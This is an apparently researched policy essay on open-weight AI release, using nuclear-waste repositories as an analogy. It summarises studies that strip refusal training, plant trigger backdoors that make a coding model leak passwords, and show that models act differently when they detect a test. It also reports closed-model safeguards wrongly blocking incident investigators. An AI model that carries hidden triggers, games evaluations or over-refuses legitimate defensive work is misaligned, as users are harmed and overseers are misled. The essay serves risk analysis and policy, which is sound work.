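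The siting argument better explains why Asse failed, while the retrievability argument explains why the failure is so expensive to correct. The two do not conflict in practice, because orderly emplacement, strong packages and accurate records cost little compared with a repository, and the KBS-3 method requires all three for safety anyway. KBS-3 is also much less exposed to Asse's faults, since crews backfill each tunnel soon after filling it with canisters.

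Asse gives less support to retrievability after closure. The mine was still open, and people noticed the brine because they were working underground. If the operator had sealed the shafts in 1978, the same poor site might have let in water unnoticed. Opponents of final disposal can fairly take this as a reason to monitor a repository for longer before sealing it. It is an even better reason not to fill or seal one without good evidence that it will work unattended.

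## Open-weight AI models: what can be done after release

The German government can still try to empty the Asse mine because all the waste is in one place. A developer that has published an AI model's weights, its trained parameters, cannot retrieve every copy, because anyone who has one can run the model without the developer knowing.

### What a developer gives up

People use closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), so every request passes through computers that the developer controls. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, Anthropic's automated systems screen requests for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons, and the company can shut down accounts. If someone finds a way around the safeguards, the developer can change them for all users at once.

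In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in mid-2026, Britain's AI Security Institute says that a developer who has published a model's weights can no longer detect and disrupt misuse, improve the safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control who uses the model, or withdraw it. The institute describes these options as "lost permanently".

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that after release the company cannot add protections or revoke access, even if attackers retrain the models to cause harm.

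Copying an open-weight model takes little time. The larger gpt-oss model is a 61-gibibyte download, which takes about an hour and a half on an ordinary 100-megabit connection. The smaller one takes less than 20 minutes and runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

Some control remains after release because many people never run a large model themselves. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on a German AI site, puts the minimum for running one leading Chinese model at 217 gigabytes, far beyond a normal laptop. Users without such hardware can go through a hosting company, which can choose to screen their requests. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) quotes a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA that describes provider-run safeguards as "no longer universally enforceable". These safeguards still protect against careless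 users and unskilled criminals, but a determined attacker can rent a machine or pick a host that doesn't screen requests.

### What remains possible

A developer can delete a model from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and ask other sites to remove their copies, but this does little to stop copies circulating. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but somebody leaked them on a file-sharing network within about a week. Meta sent takedown requests, and the weights kept circulating. Removal works much better against companies that sell access to a model, because they can be found, have reputations to protect, and can switch the service off.

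Licence terms also mainly constrain people who can be found and sued. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The licence's copyright permission is irrevocable, so by releasing the models OpenAI gave up both the legal right and the technical means to recall them. Some developers keep more legal control. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, published GLM-5.3 under more restrictive terms than the MIT licence, according to KIberblick. A restrictive licence may deter a business from misusing a model, but it will not deter someone who already intends to break the law.

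A developer can publish a safer or better version but cannot make anyone switch to it. Honest users often will if the new version is also more capable. AISI considers it a benefit of open weights that providers cannot change or retire a model that others have built on. An attacker who prefers the old version can keep using it for as long as the hardware to run it exists.

Warnings help users who might have a faulty or tampered copy. Help Net Security reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in an open model from Alibaba, using a public dataset and one rented graphics processor. When a coding tool ran the altered model, the trigger caused it to hand over a project's passwords. In another study, Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02 per cent of a model's weights.

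Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend cryptographic signatures, which let users check that a file is the one the developer published. Behavioural tests cannot replace this check, because a backdoored model behaves normally until its trigger appears. But developers have no list of who holds copies, so a warning reaches only users who are paying attention. A warning also does not stop users who tampered with the model on purpose.

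Governments can still prosecute people who use a model to commit a crime, because hacking and making weapons are illegal whatever the tool. But prosecution comes after the harm, and investigators lose a source of evidence. The developer of a closed model may have records of what a suspect asked, while a model run on a private computer leaves none with anyone else. Governments can also restrict exports. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that such controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

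All of these measures work best on people who are identifiable and mostly law-abiding. A developer's last real chance to stop the most dangerous users is when it decides whether to publish the weights, so it needs to know beforehand what those users could do with them.

### gpt-oss: a worst-case test before release

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. The larger has about 117 billion weights. OpenAI had removed some material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and trained both models to refuse dangerous requests.

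Developers of earlier open models mostly estimated the danger by measuring how often the models refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the published version, which an attacker can change. OpenAI's researchers therefore trained gpt-oss-120b, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and then measured the result.

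They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of several million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. But training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA H100 processors, which would cost about four million dollars at a rental price of two dollars an hour. The attacker's budget could have covered that, so the barrier to building a similar model must be expertise, data and the cost of failed experiments.

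The researchers first trained a version of the model to comply with dangerous requests. It refused almost none of them and kept its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology problems, giving it access to a web browser, and another on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text.

OpenAI judged the results against its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI mainly compared the results with those of o3, a closed model it had placed below High. The table combines results from the paper and the model card.

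| Test | Expert score | gpt-oss after harmful training | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above experts | Lower |
| Practical laboratory knowledge | 63% (strong individual), 80% (experts' most common answer) | Between the two | About level |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | 54% | Below experts | Lower |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | Below experts | Lower |
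| Professional hacking challenges | Not measured | Slightly better than before training, within the margin of error | 3 points lower |
| Simulated attacks on a whole network | Not measured | 0% without help | Same, 0% |

Harmful training made far more difference in biology than in hacking. The published gpt-oss model scored about zero on the long written biology questions because it refused to answer them. It had not refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed those tests for reasons such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools or abandoning a promising approach, and more practice on hacking puzzles did little to fix that.

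OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after this training.

OpenAI also asked whether the release would make open models in general more dangerous. At first it compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then a leading Chinese open model. SecureBio, a non-profit that OpenAI engaged as an outside assessor, found that the harmfully trained gpt-oss generally did better than R1-0528. Two more Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out during the assessment. OpenAI found them close enough to gpt-oss to conclude that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

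That conclusion therefore depended partly on what two competitors had published a few weeks earlier. The conclusion was probably still fair, because OpenAI had not given the other open models any harmful training and so underestimated what an attacker could do with them. But every developer can use the same reasoning, and each release then makes the next one easier to justify. Wallace and colleagues saw this problem and urged developers to consider absolute risk as well, since a series of small steps could take open models to High without any single release standing out.

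### Outside criticism of the test

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the evaluation organisation METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. They saw an early draft and unpublished details of the training data, and questioned the researchers for an hour. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they considered highly urgent. For example, it added training data on debugging lab protocols. It also created the test with unpublished protocols, because models might have been trained on the published ones.

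OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations from the reviewers. The first was to use a stronger method of getting the model's best answers in every test. OpenAI replied that partial trials suggested little extra gain. The second was to drop the published-protocol test from its risk thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test because dropping it would have left a major gap. The third was to estimate what an attacker could do by using a closed model, and gpt-oss for any questions the closed model refused. OpenAI thought this would reveal little, since closed models rarely refused the mostly harmless test questions.

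The last refusal is the weakest of the three. OpenAI acknowledges that the test questions were mostly harmless stand-ins, so they cannot show how useful an open model would be for the malicious steps that a closed model would decline. The results also do not measure what an attacker could do by combining the two kinds of model.

This account of the review is fairly open, but OpenAI chose the reviewers and wrote the summary. Wallace and colleagues also admit that their training sets were small, their tools were simple and many results were noisy. They may therefore have underestimated the worst case.

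The larger limitation is that attackers' methods will keep improving after the test. If somebody finds a much better way to train gpt-oss for harm in 2028, OpenAI can repeat the test but can't respond by tightening access, as it could with a closed model.

### gpt-oss since its release

Newer open models have overtaken gpt-oss in general ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. The table shows some of the scores that Epoch AI published with its 2026 comparison of open and closed models.

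| Model | Release | Weights | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | Closed | 147.3 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking (235B) | July 2025 | Open | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 148.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Open | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Closed | 159.4 |

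The margins of error are several points wide, so small differences mean little. But the table supports OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss did not advance open models overall, since Qwen 3 Thinking was already out and scored higher. OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than o3, but such comparisons go out of date quickly. By January 2026 an open model had matched o3 on this index, and by April another had passed GPT-5.

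The index doesn't measure the ability to cause harm, so these scores don't show that any open model has reached High in biology. But they mean that describing a new open model as "weaker than o3" would no longer be reassuring.

### Protections built into the weights

A protection built into the weights has to work against people who can change them. Refusal training, the most common kind, mostly fails this test. OpenAI's experiment removed refusals almost completely. AISI says anyone with the weights can often easily reverse refusal training, and it met few obstacles when it tested leading open models in 2026. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but this did not stop the testers. Later that year, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to The Decoder, the model helped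 write exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and helped with offensive hacking operations without pushback.

Protections can also weaken by accident. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that adapting a model to a new task, merging it with another or compressing it to save memory can weaken its safety behaviour while its performance stays the same. A company could weaken its own copy this way without noticing.

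Filtering the training data is more promising. If a model never learns something dangerous, an attacker has no hidden knowledge to bring out. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with several models of 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch after filtering out text about dual-use biology, meaning knowledge useful for both research and weapons. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge, using up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text related to biological threats and as many as 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as well as models whose protections had been added after training. Filtering did not noticeably harm their unrelated abilities.

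The models were small, however, and could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. This is an important weakness because modern models routinely search the web. In OpenAI's experiment, the biology version improved mostly because it stopped refusing and could use a browser.

OpenAI's own filtering roughly halved the amount of several kinds of biology text in the training data for gpt-oss, but it had no visible effect on the model's biology test results. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this filtering. After both were trained to comply with requests, they did about equally well on biology tests.

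The two findings are less contradictory than they look. Halving the text on a subject still leaves a model plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the subject entirely. The comparison with o4-mini is also rough because the two models probably differed in other ways. Filtering probably has to be thorough to work, and nobody has shown publicly that it protects a model as large as the leading open ones from an attacker who also has a search engine.

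Filtering seems harder to apply to hacking than to dangerous pathogens, because knowledge about pathogens is a fairly separate subject, while finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one. For example, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and improved it through more training on practical tasks such as programming, according to Diario TI's *Z.ai presenta GLM-5.3 y aplaza sus pesos por una revisión de seguridad* (2026). KIberblick reports that the model's hacking ability grew faster than Z.ai expected. Filtering the base model's data more strictly might not have prevented that growth.

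Another approach is to train the weights so that later modification either fails or ruins the model. Tamirisa and colleagues proposed one such method in 2024 and reported that it resisted modification well. Later that year, Qi and colleagues re-examined defences of this kind and found that they were very difficult to evaluate and that tests could easily make a protection look more durable than it was. In 2025 Wallace and colleagues still listed these methods among the new approaches that safe releases would probably need. In 2026 AISI judged that no current approach guarantees safety, though several together could meaningfully reduce the risk.

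### How far open models trail closed ones

MIT Technology Review found in October 2026 that the top eight models on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, were all closed. The best open models trailed them by a few months.

Epoch AI's broad index shows a similar lag for open models. In October 2025 Epoch put the average lag at three months, or about 7 points. For January to May 2026 it put the lag at four months, or 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On a test of understanding furniture assembly from photographs, Epoch found a lag of about seven months. Public benchmarks may also overstate how well open models perform, so four months is probably an underestimate.

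The gap in hacking matters most for the risk of misuse, and several organisations have measured it.

- AISI tested GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. It performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.
- CAISI thought GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking ability of any open model at its release, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.
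- The joint test of Kimi K3 placed it ahead of GLM-5.2 and far behind the leading American models.
- Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 in October 2026. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its findings, the gap was six to seven months.

It is unclear whether the gap is still narrowing, because the tests differ and closed models improve unevenly. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps ever, from two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warned that its figures did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps. On Epoch's hacking index, the best open model, GLM-5.3, was six or seven months behind when it was released in August. That puts it level with the closed models of January or February 2026, before the April jumps.

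A model that is half a year behind is still quite capable of harm. One of AISI's simulated networks takes 32 steps to attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. On the tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. However, the simulated networks had no active defenders, so a real company would be harder to attack.

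Z.ai reported, in figures reproduced by KIberblick, that GLM-5.3's score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working one-click attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had already fixed the flaws in their published code, but the fixes had not yet reached users.

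AISI sees the gap between open and closed models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. The Firefox result suggests that defenders also need to get fixes to users quickly.

### Rules on releasing weights

Much of what developers do before publishing weights is voluntary. OpenAI tested gpt-oss under its own framework. Meta, which published the Llama models, committed in February 2025 not to release any model it judged high-risk. Developers can change these policies, and they decide for themselves whether a model is too risky to release.

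In a more recent example, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 to paying customers on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks to allow further hacking tests. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said it was, to their knowledge, the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor GLM-5.3's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights. The screening and monitoring protect Z.ai's own service, and people who download the model can run it without them. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. A month later, Anthropic argued in a report that GLM-5.3 was a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it. Anthropic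 competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's Firefox result supports Anthropic's concern.

The United States has no general requirement to test a model before publishing its weights. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of certain closed models, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the framework did not cover open models at the time.

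The European Union's AI Act has imposed binding duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Every developer must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers who release a model under a genuinely open licence are exempt from most of the documentation that others have to provide, unless the model poses "systemic risk". Developers of models that pose systemic risk, whether the weights are open or closed, must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model with adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

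The Act does not forbid publishing the weights of a systemic-risk model or require the Commission's approval first. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply. Signatories agree to assess the risks and report on them to the Commission's AI Office before putting such a model on the market. One possible safety measure in the code is to delay making the weights available for download, as Z.ai did for two weeks. OpenAI signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.

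Some of these duties fit open models badly. Protecting weights against theft is pointless once they are public. A developer can report only the incidents it hears about, and it receives no data from copies running elsewhere.

The Act's definition of systemic risk may also miss capable open-weight models. The Act presumes systemic risk when training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates 4.9 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120b, 4.2 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, all about half the threshold. Its estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, more than ten times as much. Yet Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index, because developers of open models have learned to get similar ability from far less computing.

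The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities. But unless it does so before release, a developer can publish a highly capable model below the threshold without the Act requiring any test like OpenAI's.

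## Does the argument for passive safety support open-weight release?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison between nuclear waste disposal and the release of open-weight models, so neither repository engineers nor AI researchers have had a chance to correct the one below. The nearest link between the two fields is the safety case, which AI researchers adopted from older industries where failures can kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, cites a 2004 NEA report on handling uncertainty in safety cases.

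*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) requires the developer to state the scope in which a safety case is valid. SKB can do this easily because its safety case covers one site, one design and a known quantity of fuel. The scope for an open-weight model has to include whatever anybody does to the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety consultancy Concordia AI wrote with the model developer Z.ai, therefore tells developers to assess the whole range of modified versions that might follow a release.

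SKB and Posiva can argue for passive safety because of features of spent fuel, the bedrock and how the two countries make decisions. Open-weight models lack most of these features.

### The hazard and its surroundings

Spent fuel becomes less dangerous on its own, so a barrier only has to last until the fuel has decayed enough, though that takes a very long time. A copy of a model's weights will work as well in 2060 as it does today. It may become more dangerous for a while, as hardware gets cheaper and people find better ways to use old models. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper on advanced AI, lists this among the main risks of open weights, because later improvements can take a system well beyond what its developer saw in testing.

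The harm a model can do may still decline as the world around it changes. A model that is good at attacking the software of 2026 becomes much less useful to attackers once people have fixed the flaws. This is less reassuring in biology. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that capable models could help someone turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons quickly and with widely available materials, while building defences would take years at best. Nobody can calculate when such a model would become harmless, although physicists can calculate how much plutonium will be left in a canister after 24,000 years.

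The surroundings of a repository also do not react to it. Groundwater at Forsmark may turn out to be more corrosive than SKB expects, but it does not search for the weakest canister. People do search for weaknesses, and they tell each other what they find. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups who might misuse a model:

- ordinary users, who rely on tricks and tools that others have published
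- skilled developers with a single powerful computer
- professional teams that can retrain a model fully
- well-resourced actors with money, data and computing power comparable to the developer's

If even one team in the last two groups succeeds, it can publish a version without the safeguards for ordinary users to download and run. Safeguards that stop 99 out of 100 attackers may therefore protect very few people.

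A repository does face one kind of intelligent adversary, a thief who wants plutonium. SKB argues that nobody could hide the excavation this would require, but nobody else could see a person retraining a model at home.

### Barriers and evidence

A KBS-3 canister sits behind several barriers that mostly fail for different reasons. For example, if three barriers each have a one in ten chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand. If the same event causes all three to fail, the chance is one in ten. KBS-3 falls somewhere between these cases, because the copper depends partly on the clay for protection.

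After release, a model has at most two or three barriers of its own: refusal training, any attempt to make it forget dangerous knowledge, and the effect of leaving material out of the training data. Screening and monitoring stay with the developer. The barriers that remain are much closer to the bad case, because somebody who holds the weights can attack all of them with the same tools. Tse and colleagues report that retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated some of the best methods for making a model forget, because those methods had hidden the knowledge without removing it.

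Filtering the training data is the closest equivalent to a copper shell. It needs no attention after release, and nobody can switch it off. But the Deep Ignorance experiments showed that a filtered model can still use dangerous information someone supplies. The computer scientists Bengio and Hadfield-Menell, with co-authors, list 16 open technical challenges in making open-weight models safe, from training data to evaluation, so researchers in the field do not regard the barriers as finished.

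Other barriers, such as security updates and checks by companies that make DNA to order, are outside the model. Tse and colleagues call this societal resilience. With these defences in place, society could better absorb harm, so a developer could release a more capable model. This is a sensible way to think about risk, and the defences play the same role as bedrock in KBS-3. But people have to run and pay for them, so a safety case that depended on them would be active, like one for a repository that relied on guards.

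The evidence that protections will last is also weaker for open models than for repositories. The rock at Forsmark and Olkiluoto is more than a billion years old, and geologists can look for traces of what past ice ages did to it. Scientists can disagree about such records, as they did about the coins from the *Vasa*, but the records are long. Meta's first LLaMA leaked in 2023 and OpenAI published gpt-oss in 2025, so nobody has observed the protections in a capable open model for even five years while methods of attack improved.

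Laboratory tests do not make up for this either. According to Tse and colleagues, advanced models increasingly behave differently when they detect a test. Several years without a known catastrophe from open models are reassuring about the models of those years but weak evidence about more capable ones.

### Location, time and responsibility

A closed repository keeps its canisters in one place, so a determined state could still mine them. Publishing weights is more like scattering a material than burying it. In autumn 2026, GLM-5.3's page on Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads over a month, 37 compressed versions and three retrained ones. Repeated and automated downloads inflate the download count, so far fewer people probably have a copy, but Z.ai has no list of them. A published model is therefore not retrievable even in the weak sense that buried fuel is.

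The Nordic countries also moved slowly. In Sweden, more than 80 years will pass between the first presentation of KBS-3 and the closing of the last shaft, and throughout that time somebody can refuse, postpone or change the plan. A developer can also stop after training, after testing or after offering the model as a hosted service, but these points can be a few weeks apart, and the same company usually decides at each one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reasonably concludes that irreversibility makes every action before release more important.

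Finally, the Swedish and Finnish states will be responsible for the repositories after the companies are gone, and the companies paid into funds while they were earning money from the fuel. No state appears to have accepted a comparable duty for a published model, and no fund exists to cover the damage one might cause. If a model turns out after release to be unacceptably dangerous, Tse and colleagues can offer only a response by hosting companies, users and authorities.

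### Models that are passively safe

None of this matters for a model that cannot do serious harm in anyone's hands. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones and recommend full release for those in the green zone. A model belongs there when the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original and modified versions, including maliciously retrained ones. Swedish regulators have a very similar requirement for a repository, which must be safe without relying on anyone to correct it later.

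The argument for passive safety supports open release of any model that would stay safe after somebody removed its refusals, as many of the models on Hugging Face surely would. It does not support releasing a model that would become dangerous without them. Regulators would never license a repository that was safe only if nobody disturbed the canisters, in a place where thousands of people were trying to disturb them.

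Supporters of open weights could use the argument for passive safety against closed models. They could say that a closed model is rather like the spent fuel in the pools at Clab, which stays safe only as long as a company guards the site and remains solvent. On this view, anyone who distrusts institutions enough to bury nuclear waste should also distrust an AI company's promise to look after a dangerous model for decades.

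This is a good objection to keeping such a model forever, but it does not follow that the company should publish it. Spent fuel already exists and nobody has a practical way to destroy it, so the choice is between guarding it indefinitely and burying it. A developer can delete weights, although it would lose a valuable product and copies might have leaked. Closed weights do not force later generations to guard them, as stored spent fuel does.

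### When a remedy is worth its cost

Whether to keep a remedy available depends on the chance p that somebody later finds a serious flaw, the loss L from that flaw without a remedy, the loss R with one, and the harm d caused by keeping the remedy available.

Without a remedy, the expected loss is pL. With one, it is pR + d, because the cost of keeping the option arises whether or not there is a flaw. The remedy is worth keeping if pR + d is smaller than pL, which is the same as

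p(L − R) > d

The numbers in this table are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

| Case | p | L | R | d | p(L − R) | Keep the remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw very unlikely | 0.001 | 1000 | 100 | 2 | 0.9 | No |
| Flaw more likely | 0.01 | 1000 | 100 | 2 | 9 | Yes |
| Flaw more likely, but hard to detect or correct | 0.01 | 1000 | 900 | 2 | 1 | No |
| Flaw very unlikely, but the option costs almost nothing | 0.001 | 1000 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Yes |

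With the figures in the first two rows, the answer changes at p = 2/900, or about one in 450. So if one expert puts the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand and another puts it at one in a hundred, they will reach opposite conclusions even if they agree on everything else and both reason correctly.

The last two rows roughly describe a KBS-3 repository. While the tunnels are still open, keeping canisters retrievable costs little and helps if a weld is bad or a record is false, so SKB's requirement to do so makes sense even if flaws are rare. After closure, a flaw would be hard to notice and very expensive to correct, so R is close to L. Leaving shafts open to avoid this would raise d, since war or neglect could leave the site unsealed. Finland and Sweden can therefore sensibly want retrievability before closure and give it up afterwards.

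When a developer hosts its model, R can be far below L, because the developer can correct a flaw for all users within hours or days of finding it. This is harder than it sounds, since the developer must detect the flaw first. Here d consists mostly of the benefits people miss while they cannot download the weights, and p is probably much higher than for a repository that engineers have studied for decades. All three differences favour keeping the remedy for at least some time.

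The inequality cannot settle whether to release a model, because nobody knows the real values of its terms. A flaw that helps somebody start a pandemic could make L so large that even a tiny p is enough to count against release. People who value openness highly will set d higher. The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* weighs likely deaths against benefits for models at different levels of capability. At one dangerous level, its author would not campaign for release because of the likely deaths, but thinks people who worry about still larger risks should not campaign against it either. At higher levels, the author expects release to do more harm than good.

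### A hosted period before publication

If the harm from delay grows with time and the chance of finding something new shrinks, developers should wait for a while and then publish. In a staged release, the developer does this by first offering the model through its own service and publishing the weights later. The hosted period corresponds to the years before a repository closes.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of someone discovering a serious flaw is 1 per cent in the first month of hosting and halves every month after that. Discovering a flaw in time saves 900 units, and each month of delay loses 2.

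| Month | Chance of discovering a serious flaw | Expected loss avoided | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 4.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.25% | 2.25 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.125% | 1.1 | 2 |

The developer should publish after three months. A fourth month of delay would lose more than it is likely to save, although undiscovered flaws may remain. A two-week delay would be better than none but far too short on these figures.

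Z.ai announced a two-week period for GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai first gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Tse and colleagues present the release as an example of good practice, but Z.ai staff helped write that account.

Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques usually got past the model's safeguards. Testers outside Anthropic have reported similar findings about refusal training. The delay gave defenders some time but does not seem to have produced lasting protections.

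Months of normal use of a hosted model might also reveal little about the dangers of publishing its weights, because users cannot retrain it freely and the developer's screening hides some of what it could do. SKB's test at Äspö had a similar weakness, because a canister with electric heaters could not show how crews would cope with radiation. To make the hosted period useful, the developer has to imitate attackers, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It can also give outside auditors supervised full access to the weights, which Tse and colleagues consider necessary for testing an open model.

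A hosted period is also pointless if the developer will release the weights regardless of what it finds. SSM faces a similar difficulty with SKB's later approvals. Some developers have held back from open release. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary that opposes such caution, reports that Meta delayed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth, and suggested it might keep future models behind paywalls.

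Competition discourages long delays before open release, a pressure SKB and Posiva did not face in burying spent fuel. Open models trail closed ones in hacking by well under a year, so a developer that hosts its model for a year before releasing the weights would expect a rival to publish something as good in the meantime. The developer would then have lost customers without keeping the capability from anyone. One developer achieves little by waiting alone, which is a reason for shared rules on hosted periods.

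### Added risk beyond existing models

In a July 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to build up its ability to monitor open-weight models but to "refrain from immediately restricting" them. The wiki page *Open Source Safety*, which quotes the report, links this advice to the idea of marginal risk, the harm that an open model makes possible beyond what people can already do without it. The *International AI Safety Report*, written for governments by a group of experts, said in January 2025 that there was now broad agreement on judging openness by marginal risk.

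This is a good argument when the baseline is right. If criminals can already do something with a search engine or last year's open model, withholding a new model achieves nothing. What an attacker can do without being watched is a better baseline than what the best closed model can do, because attackers can't use open and closed models in the same way. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that hackers who used hosted models risked the provider later exposing their methods and targets, and that this risk, which GLM-5.2 removed, held many of them back.

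Small increases also add up, as Wallace and colleagues warned. If ten releases each increased the expected harm by a tenth, it would end up about 2.6 times as high as it started. Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time. Swedish regulation avoids the problem for repositories by setting an absolute limit on risk, so SKB could not get a licence by showing that Forsmark was only slightly worse than another repository.

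NTIA's advice also came before any open model could build working attacks on a modern browser, as GLM-5.3 later did. Its advice to monitor models has held up better than its advice against immediate restrictions.

### Defence and research

The best example of a defensive use of an open-weight model comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Its investigators wanted to reverse-engineer the attack, but the safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus misclassified their requests as an attempt to write an exploit and blocked them, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, instead. The companies that kept control of their models had made them less useful to victims who urgently needed help.

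Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies made the general argument in an open letter that July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They wrote that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that many teams will find and fix more flaws in a model than one team will. Some research on how models work also requires access to the parameters, which a hosted service does not provide. Independent scientists can repeat each other's experiments on an open model.

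Amodei agreed with much of the letter but thought it at least as likely that wide access would help attackers more than defenders. He wanted tests before release to answer the question. His example of viruses is strong, but it is less clear who would benefit more in hacking, where attackers and defenders need similar skills.

Limited access can also help defenders. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 software vulnerabilities before attackers had anything similar, according to Fasano and colleagues. But Anthropic chose which organisations to trust, and a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software may not be chosen by any company. Controlled downloads for approved researchers and longer lists of trusted defenders would partly meet this objection, but the Hugging Face case suggests that companies have been slow to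 arrange them.

### Concentration of power

According to *Media Monitor*, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. If only a few companies control the most capable systems, they can set prices, refuse customers and decide what AI assistants will discuss. The AI Frontiers commentary warns of "digital feudalism". The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* adds that restrictions would make it easier for a government to interfere with people's access to information.

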